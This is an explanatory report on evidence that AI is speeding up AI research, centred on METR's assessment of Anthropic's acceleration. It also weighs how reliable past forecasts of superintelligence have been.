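Judgement is harder to score than speed, so METR asked its own researchers to rate AI-designed tests of AI systems. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful, but the best models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, where answers are also hard to check quickly.

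OpenAI's researchers likewise think they are still better than AI at choosing promising ideas and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One doubted that the advantage in choosing ideas would last long. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends for work that is hard to check, so nobody can yet give a reliable doubling time for research judgement.

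## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and most of the increase probably comes from its use of AI in research. Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

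### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, together putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know how much the company's progress had sped up, how much of that was due to AI, and whether any bottleneck was likely to slow it down again.

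According to Zvi, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents and the results of internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

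Those models matter because a company can use a new model in its own research long before customers see it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that Anthropic finished training between July and October, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR recorded the day when most employees could start using a model, which puts models that were never released on the same timeline as public ones.

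METR had not expected to find much acceleration. Ideas tend to get harder to find, and part of AI progress comes from ever larger training runs, so METR thought a much faster pace would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

### How much faster?

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

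Other ways of estimating the acceleration give different answers:

| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

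Brinsa points out that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the method of turning test results into points. Suppose a model improves from 80 to 90 percent on a benchmark. How much ability it has gained depends on how much harder the questions it used to fail are than the others. METR got the range of 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 by trying different assumptions about the mix of easy and hard tasks. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

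METR offers two explanations for why the figure is only 1.4 when all developers are included. Anthropic's early scores may understate how fast its models were improving, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress.

The slow early period could strongly affect the estimate, because METR divides the new rate by the old one. If Anthropic's scores would otherwise have risen by 20 points a year instead of 15, the same recent growth would be an acceleration of only 1.45 times. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, with no sign of a doubling. The two companies' indexes may not be comparable, but the evidence for a large acceleration comes only from Anthropic.

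METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Some disagreed, and METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, where somebody can state the goal clearly and check the result.

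### A single jump, or a lasting change?

Claude Mythos Preview scored so well that it alone could account for much of the acceleration. A one-off jump would have very different consequences from a lasting change of pace. If Mythos had added ten points and nothing else had changed, Anthropic would have gained the equivalent of eight months of progress at the old rate, then continued at that rate.

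The newer unreleased models continue the faster trend, which makes a lasting change more likely. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes those newer models.

There could also have been both a jump and a faster pace. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that the scores fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, or about 25 points a year. There have been too few models since the jump to tell from the chart whether this account or METR's steeper line is right. In both, Anthropic's pace has risen substantially.

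### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times its old level, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2). At METR's low and high figures for the overall acceleration, 1.3 and 3, the same share implies that AI makes progress about 1.2 or 2.1 times as fast.

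METR is confident about one part of this estimate, that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute growth at the old rate was already part of the earlier trend, so only faster growth could have made the trend steeper. This answers sceptics who attributed the acceleration to heavier spending on compute, but only for training runs. Extra staff, better data or more compute for experiments could still have contributed.

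The rest of the attribution is much less certain. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about how much was due to AI.

The interviews do give a plausible account of how AI helps. One researcher said testing an idea once meant a day or two of programming, so some experiments never happened. Now that AI does much of this work, researchers try far more ideas. Staff said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people in this way and makes few important contributions entirely on its own.

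### Why employees report much larger gains

In informal emoji polls on Slack in October 2026, Anthropic's employees reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae, its reasons were that employees put little effort into their answers and that a gain in one person's work does not mean an equal gain for the whole company. A company's code output, each employee's productivity and the pace at which its models improve can grow at very different rates.

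#### Code

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its shared programs in May. This figure measures how much coding people have handed over to Claude, but not how much faster they finish projects. Anthropic's engineers also produce about eight times as much code as before 2025, though some of it may be longer than necessary or written for tasks that would not have been worth a person's time.

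Researchers also do much besides writing code. Suppose programming takes up half of a ten-day project, and AI makes that half eight times as fast. The project still takes 5.6 days, so the overall work is only 1.8 times as fast.

#### Personal productivity

Extra speed adds less value than it seems to, because people who can finish more tasks also take on some they would not have bothered with before. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave lower estimates, which is one reason to suspect that other respondents were exaggerating.

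People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some of their tasks but not on others. AI slowed them down by about 20 percent, but afterwards they thought it had made them about 20 percent faster.

That result is now history, because the tools have improved enormously since. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust its results:

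- More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If they are the people AI helps most, the trial underestimates its benefits.
- METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered.
- Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task took.

The 2025 trial is therefore good evidence that people judge their own speed badly, and poor evidence about what AI does for programmers now.

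Anthropic has relied on staff surveys in its safety reports too. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's survey gave little evidence for it. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

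The AI safety group Redwood Research discussed a later survey of Anthropic's staff in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The essay asks Anthropic to define precisely what it thinks has sped up, and by how much, or to consider leaving such surveys out of its technical reports. It favors having an outside group question the staff.

#### The pace of the laboratory

Even if individual researchers become more productive, the laboratory as a whole speeds up by less, because its computing power does not grow with their productivity. If labour has a weight of one-third in research, making every researcher 12 times as productive multiplies research effort by only 2.3.

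The polls may therefore conflict with METR's estimate less than they seem to. With the same weight for labour, AI would have to make labour about five times as productive to speed up the laboratory 1.7-fold. Employees would then be overstating their gains by a factor of two or three, which is quite possible in an informal emoji vote. But a different weight would change the result a lot, so this calculation can't confirm METR's figure.

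### How much research does AI lead?

Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the index needs an independent check before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would still take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. To reach METR's 1.7, AI has to help people with the work they still lead, which fits what the staff said in interviews.

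Claude is still much weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic compares its progress to an employee's career:

1. A new employee gets a task that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button.
2. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down, and works out how to reach it.
3. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on at all.

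Claude's judgement about goals still has large gaps in both engineering and research. METR similarly found in the autumn that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

OpenAI's agents succeed at real research tasks far more often than they did in March 2026, and according to The Indian Express, the company says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. But a higher success rate speeds up OpenAI's research only if those tasks were holding it up, and an agent that saves someone three hours on a report does little for a project that is waiting for chips.

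### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could tell readers where material was missing and whether a finding depended on it.

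Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions match his own and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

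His reason for the redactions is plausible, since competitors would want to know what doubled Anthropic's pace. But readers have to trust METR on much of the case. Even with all the evidence, METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to combine it, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR has some independence from Anthropic. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

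Investors could be another source of pressure. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* mentions that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might have gained from a reputation for rapid progress. However, its public statements had tended to be cautious. It wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

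METR also saw a private version of that August report, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the report's indicators. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, so "roughly two" would have been more informative than "not yet". METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

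Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Zvi quotes. Based on METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

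### Why didn't the public data show it?

In September 2026, before METR published its assessment, Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI-driven research had not visibly sped up AI progress. The public record supported him, as scores on Epoch AI's index had risen steadily since 2024. He also estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research was far too weak to sustain itself.

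METR's assessment answers the claim that there was no sign of acceleration. Much of the evidence was inside Anthropic, in unreleased models, so public data covering the whole industry could easily miss it. An acceleration at one company also might not show up in the best score across all companies, especially if that company started behind the others.

Naam's argument from November is harder to answer. He argued that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of real research, and the short time horizons of OpenAI's agents on real research support him. He used little data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

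METR's assessment doesn't settle this, because AECI also consists of tasks that are easy to check. METR says this might make AECI overestimate the acceleration, but also notes that AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effect on real work. So Anthropic's models may be improving at well-specified tasks twice as fast as before, while their usefulness for open-ended research grows at a different rate.

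### Is the acceleration sustaining itself?

METR's assessment is also consistent with Naam's estimate that the feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. If a laboratory doubled its pace and then stayed at the new pace, its AECI scores would follow a steeper straight line. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the line would keep bending upwards even if Anthropic stopped adding chips and staff. But METR measured progress while Anthropic was still hiring and scaling up its training runs.

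METR's figures allow a rough check of how strong the feedback is. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity has to double with every 4.5 points of capability for the acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic's models have been gaining about 29 points a year, so productivity would have to double more than six times a year. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, it has provided less than one doubling. Averaged over the year, the feedback was therefore about an eighth of the strength needed, which is within the range Naam estimated.

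A recent increase might not show in the average. In the most extreme case, the whole gain would have come with the last 4.5 points, or about eight weeks of progress. The feedback would then have about three-quarters of the required strength, or slightly more than required using METR's high figure for the acceleration. AECI points may also not be quite equivalent to points on Epoch AI's index.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident that it found them all. Anthropic could investigate AI's effect more directly by recording how its pace of development changes each time it starts using a better model. Staff and computing power usually grow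 more gradually, so a sudden increase in pace after each new model would be strong evidence that AI was responsible.

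## Is extrapolation good enough evidence for such a forecast?

Nobody has seen a machine improve itself far beyond the human level. The closest observation is METR's finding that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, with people still leading most of the research. To predict superintelligence, forecasters have to extend a growth curve, argue from an analogy, or run a model whose inputs they partly guessed.

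Each of these can fail without warning. Von Foerster's population curve fitted the data for decades before its forecast failed, the analogy with human culture rests on one case, and the models of AI research are very sensitive to a single uncertain number. A forecast of superintelligence also has to extrapolate both to future years and to levels of ability that nobody has measured. Thorstad thinks the people who make such an extraordinary claim bear the burden of proof.

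### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, gives the bluntest version of the objection. Sixty years after Good's paper, he writes, the record contains no case of what Good described. He makes four claims about the evidence up to November 2025:

- No system has kept improving itself without human help. Experiments brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off.
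- People came up with every major new design of 2023 to 2025.
- Each further gain has cost more money and computing power, when it should cost less if models were automating their own development.
- The curve of progress has no bend in it.

A year later, the first two claims still mostly hold. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI makes few important contributions entirely on its own, and the progress of METR's agents in the NanoGPT speedrun levelled off much as El Louadi describes.

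His claim that nothing had accelerated was doubtful even when he made it. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons had both been rising faster since about 2024, though neither change amounted to an explosion.

El Louadi's chart could not have shown an acceleration from better algorithms. The line he labels as observed progress plots predicted error, not test results. He calculated it from the growth of training compute using a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to the compute used in training. Because compute grew exponentially, the line came out straight on his axes, whatever better algorithms or AI assistants had contributed. It is therefore circular for him to cite the straight line as confirmation that progress depends entirely on the resources people supply.

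He compares annual research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with yearly gains on the MMLU test, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This comparison is flawed because the best models already score close to 90 percent on MMLU, so they can't gain another 16 points however much they improve.

El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make us more sceptical. How much more depends on whether we would have expected one by now if Good had been right. Good thought the explosion would start once a machine could design machines better than people can, and no machine can do that yet. Its absence is therefore only weak evidence against the mechanism he proposed, though it is strong evidence against forecasts that gave early dates. El Louadi allows that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration.

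### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objects to how people use such forecasts. He describes arguments that start with a possibility and end with a demand. It is legitimate to say that if researchers ever learned to stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. In the shortened version of this argument, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already complicit in murder. This drops the condition, so a discussion about the present becomes one about an imagined future.

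Nordmann wrote about human enhancement, but people can easily drop the condition from forecasts about AI too. Davidson and Houlden's simulations start with AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company, and in about 60 percent of them, three years of progress then happen within one year. Reporting this as a 60 percent chance of an intelligence explosion leaves out the condition that such AI must first exist. If it had a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2035, the figure would fall to 30 percent, and even that treats a share of simulations as a probability.

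His best example of careless extrapolation is about brain implants. In 2002 paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, they might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

Two measurements fit many different curves. If the speed had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would have reached about 1.4 million bits a minute by 2020, but only about 170 if it had kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years. Ordinary speech, spelled out letter by letter, is roughly 6,000 bits a minute, so neither calculation gives the workshop's answer.

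Nordmann's deeper reason for doubt was that patients had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and nobody knew how to find a thought in the brain, so in his view no trend yet led from sending bits to reading thoughts. Speech-speed communication did not arrive by 2020. In 2023, though, a team at Stanford enabled a paralysed woman to communicate at 62 words a minute, more than a third of normal speaking speed. The team decoded her attempts to move her mouth, so Nordmann was right that nobody was close to reading thoughts. But the technology got much further without thought-reading than he seems to have expected.

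*Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) questions whether technology is accelerating at all. Nordmann's grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, while he had mainly seen that of computers. This is a fair reply to Kurzweil's claim that technology as a whole is speeding up, but it matters less for the narrower claim that AI research will speed up once AI does it.

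Nordmann contrasts these forecasts with climate change. People checked whether the warming trend was real before asking what to do about it, and nobody had to assume a scientific breakthrough to believe in it. He complains that Nick Bostrom reversed the burden of proof by arguing that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann is right that ignorance isn't evidence, but that also means it can't show that 2050 will look like today, so somebody with little to go on should give a wide range of dates instead of assuming that nothing will happen.

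### What happened to the earlier forecasts?

Some forecasts of superhuman machines are old enough to check. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because enthusiasts had been making similar promises for decades, he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also quoted Good's judgement that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear in the twentieth century. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) forecast only the hardware.

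| Forecast | Basis | What should happen, and when | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Personal judgement | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not by 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Falling cost of computing | Enough computing power for a human mind in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010; robots with human intelligence common within fifty years | Hardware arrived in time; robots open until 2038 |
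| Vinge, 1993 | Mainly the hardware trend | Greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and probably between 2005 and 2030 | Thirty years ended in 2023 without it; wider range still open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Falling cost of computing | Hardware to match the brain in cheap machines in the 2020s | Roughly met |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Exponential growth of computing | A $1,000 computer that matches the brain by about 2019; a computer that passes the Turing test by 2029 | Hardware missed by his own estimate of the brain; test still open |
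| Kurzweil, 2005 | Law of accelerating returns | Singularity in 2045 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | The same | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity in 2045 | Open |

No forecast in the table of a machine that surpasses people in general ability has come true yet, and the dates that have passed were too early. The most important forecasts fall between 2029 and 2045. The forecasts are also not independent, because Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all extended the same hardware trend, and Vinge cited Moravec as his source for it.

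In a Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The outcome depends on the rules. In an experiment published in 2025, judges who had five minutes picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil has bet that a machine will pass by 2029 under much stricter rules, with hours of questioning.

Moravec's hardware forecasts did well because they extended a measurable trend, the price of computing. He also had to estimate the brain's computing power. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he compared computer vision programs with the human retina and estimated that the retina does the work of a computer running a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he multiplied to get 100 trillion. Graphics cards costing one or two thousand dollars now do roughly that many simple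 calculations per second, but they don't think like people, and the most capable AI models need far more hardware.

Other estimates of the brain's computing power differed widely. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the first group should have expected hardware as powerful as the brain by about 2007 and the second by about 2042, a gap of 35 years that would remain even if the hardware trend were known perfectly.

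Hardware might not have been the obstacle. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his adviser in the 1970s, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought computers were already powerful enough and the field needed a few theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec disagreed. In his 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that computers were a million times too weak and that engineers could close the gap in ten years, with human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". In later forecasts, he allowed much more time.

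Other forecasters have kept to their dates. Vinge repeated his range of 2005 to 2030 in *The Technological Singularity* (2010), and Kurzweil has said 2029 for a quarter of a century. The old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away therefore doesn't apply to them, but keeping to a date doesn't make it more likely to be right.

### Are the experts just guessing?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked for patterns in a much larger collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

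Predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions placed it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of the end of their expected lifespan.

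The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not identify who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each forecaster had reached a date, where "expert authority" meant relying on expert intuition without giving further reasons. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and pointed out that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had shared their data.

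Armstrong then redid the comparison by occupation:

| Who made the forecast | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working towards AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. People who expect AGI soon may also be more likely to work on it, so AGI researchers' optimism could have led them into the field as much as it reflects what they know.

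The clustering is still a bad sign. If evidence had determined the dates, forecasters in 1970 and 2000 should have named roughly the same year, but many named years about equally far in the future. However, people who publish a date are not a random sample. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s appear to have correctly expected human-level AI to take more than forty years.

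Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for the poor record has held up better than their comparison of experts. Research on expert judgement finds that people become good at predicting when they get quick feedback, and someone who predicts human-level AI thirty years ahead gets none. Armstrong and Sotala advised breaking the problem into parts and making shorter-term predictions along the way. Forecasters have now made enough of these predictions to see how they turn out.

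### Errors in the other direction

METR's data on time horizons allow a simple test of extrapolation. In the early data, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. Extending the trend from there would have given a forecast of about 3.2 hours for early February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, but METR measured about 12 hours for that model. At the old rate, models would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, so the extrapolation was more than a year too slow.

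The comparison is imperfect because the 60-minute figure comes from before METR's correction of March 2026 and the 12-hour figure from after it, and because METR changed its set of tasks in between. The correction was at most 20 percent, and applying it to the starting point too could only have lowered the prediction, to 2.5 hours at the lowest. Even the bottom of METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is well above the predicted 3.2 hours.

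METR's original paper had already noted that the trend looked faster among the newest models it tested. With a doubling time of four months, the prediction for February 2026 would have been about 7.4 hours, inside the interval. In the spring of 2025, the data were consistent with both predictions, and choosing between them required judging whether the faster recent trend was a fluke.

Forecasters who relied on judgement also guessed too low. In a tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, and superforecasters with strong records on other subjects, how AI would do on several tests over the following years. These are the average probabilities they gave to results as good as the ones that AI achieved:

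| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from mathematics contests | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, which suggests that knowing the field helps over a few years. But four questions are a small sample, and the errors probably share a cause, since few people in 2022 expected language models to improve so quickly. Developers also work hard to raise test scores. Informed people underestimated what AI would do on clear-cut tasks, but it is unclear whether they would also underestimate its progress at running a research programme.

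Long-range forecasts have tended to predict human-level AI too early, while several recent short-range forecasts predicted AI test results too late. The unreliability of extrapolation is a good reason to widen a forecast in both directions, but not to assume that progress will be slower than the trend.

### Which extrapolations deserve trust?

Extending a time horizon to a month is extrapolation, because no measured task is that long. Estimating how a model would do on two-hour tasks from its results on one-hour and four-hour tasks is interpolation, since the estimate falls between existing measurements. The scale does not extend beyond the human level, because a task's length is the time a person takes to complete it, which is undefined for tasks that no person can do.

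Some parts of the forecast need no extrapolation, because machines have already far surpassed people at chess and Go. The claim that they will do the same across nearly all cognitive work generalises from a few fields to many others. Only the claim that AI research will keep accelerating itself has no observed case to support it.

Extrapolation is also more reliable when forecasters know what causes the trend. MIRI points out that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, while the development of technology is messier. Astronomers know the laws that govern the Moon's motion, so they can use them to work out whether something is about to change its course, which they couldn't do from a curve fitted to past data alone.

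Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a trend whose cause is unclear by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, seems to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. Nordmann adds that chip companies adopted it as a plan and spent whatever it took to keep up, so it was partly self-fulfilling. Hanson's growth modes do worse on this test, because they imply that the industrial revolution was bound to happen at about the time it did.

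Researchers understand the causes of AI trends less well than those of the Moon's motion, but better than those of Hanson's growth modes. They know that the main inputs are chips, data, staff and better algorithms, and that a cut in spending would slow progress. If investors had lost interest in 2023, today's models would almost certainly be weaker. This knowledge helps to predict a slowdown, but nobody has a comparable account of how fast AI would improve if AI ran the research.

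Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that needs only more work and money from progress that needs a new insight. People can predict the first kind reasonably well, much as a manager can estimate when a video game will be finished, but nobody knows how to predict when an insight will come. Their example in 2012 was the Riemann Hypothesis. They took its great age as a hint that a proof was probably not close. If the proof that Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 holds up, the problem was solved 14 years later, with help from a kind of system that did not exist when they wrote.

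Even a well-understood trend becomes less useful with distance. Depending on the starting year, METR's data gave doubling times of 196 or 89 days. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, they lead to these horizons:

| Years ahead | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 hours | 206 hours |
| 2 | 159 hours, about a month of work | 3,500 hours, nearly two working years |
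| 4 | 2,100 hours, about one working year | a million hours, about 500 working years |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of about 5 after one year and about 500 after four. The first gap is small enough to plan around, but by the fourth year the forecast depends far more on the choice of doubling time than on any measurement.

Forecasts that rely on a long chain of conversions have a similar problem. Nordmann criticised people who applied Moore's law for computer chips to medical tests, where faster measurement does not by itself help doctors treat anyone. Some AI forecasts go from computing power to test scores, from test scores to useful work, and from useful work to the speed of research. Even a single conversion can lose much of the apparent gain, as the gap between time horizons on METR's tasks and on real research at OpenAI shows.

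### What would count as direct evidence?

A further rise in test scores would only lengthen the curve. Direct evidence would show AI improving AI, and these observations would provide it:

- A laboratory's pace of progress keeps increasing for a year or more while its chips and staff stay the same.
- An AI system proposes a major new method, tests it and puts it into use without people supplying the idea, and the resulting model then does the same again.
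- Each further gain takes less human work and less computing power than the one before, on a measure that has no ceiling.
- AI solves long-standing problems in several unrelated fields, including some where the answers are slow to check, and solves them faster than large teams of experts could.

The first three would be evidence of the feedback, and they are similar to El Louadi's list of what has been missing. The last would be evidence of superintelligence however it came about. There could also be equally direct evidence against an explosion. For example, if AI did nearly all the research at a company and the company's pace of progress stayed flat or fell, the returns to research would probably be too low for the feedback to sustain itself.

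In 1993, Vinge proposed a test of his forecast. If the singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Computing power kept growing, so the test did not rule out his forecast, but this showed only that one possible obstacle had not stopped progress.

### The cost of waiting

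El Louadi recommends assigning a low probability to catastrophe from superintelligence in the near term until there is concrete, replicable evidence. That works well when the evidence arrives long before the event, but in an accelerating process it may not arrive that early. If an AI system's ability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, an observer needs two complete doublings to see that they are getting shorter. By then, 18 of the 24 months before the curve reaches infinity have passed. In the slower case where r is 2, the first two doublings take half of the 41 months.

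Outsiders also learn late about what happens inside the laboratories. They learned of Anthropic's acceleration about a year after it began, and much of the evidence is still secret. Vinge thought the decisive event might surprise even the researchers who caused it.

Acting too early also has drawbacks. Nordmann considers ethical attention scarce and thinks people should not spend it on futures that are not credible. El Louadi fears that money and regulation will go to imagined dangers while a few companies gain control of most of the world's computing power and present themselves as the only ones who can keep AI safe.

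How much evidence a decision needs depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Requiring AI companies to record how fast their models improve would do little harm if no intelligence explosion ever came, and it would produce some of the direct evidence that is missing. A long halt to AI research would do a great deal of harm if the forecast was wrong, so the case for one needs much more than a few years of upward trend.

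## What do forecasters expect now, and why do they disagree?

In November 2026 several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates for superintelligence earlier by years, and some now think it could arrive in 2027. Larger groups surveyed earlier in the year gave dates from the early 2030s to about 2050 for AI that only roughly matches people.

The nonprofit AI Futures Project published the most detailed of the new forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that before 2028 AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, so that it could automate all white-collar work.

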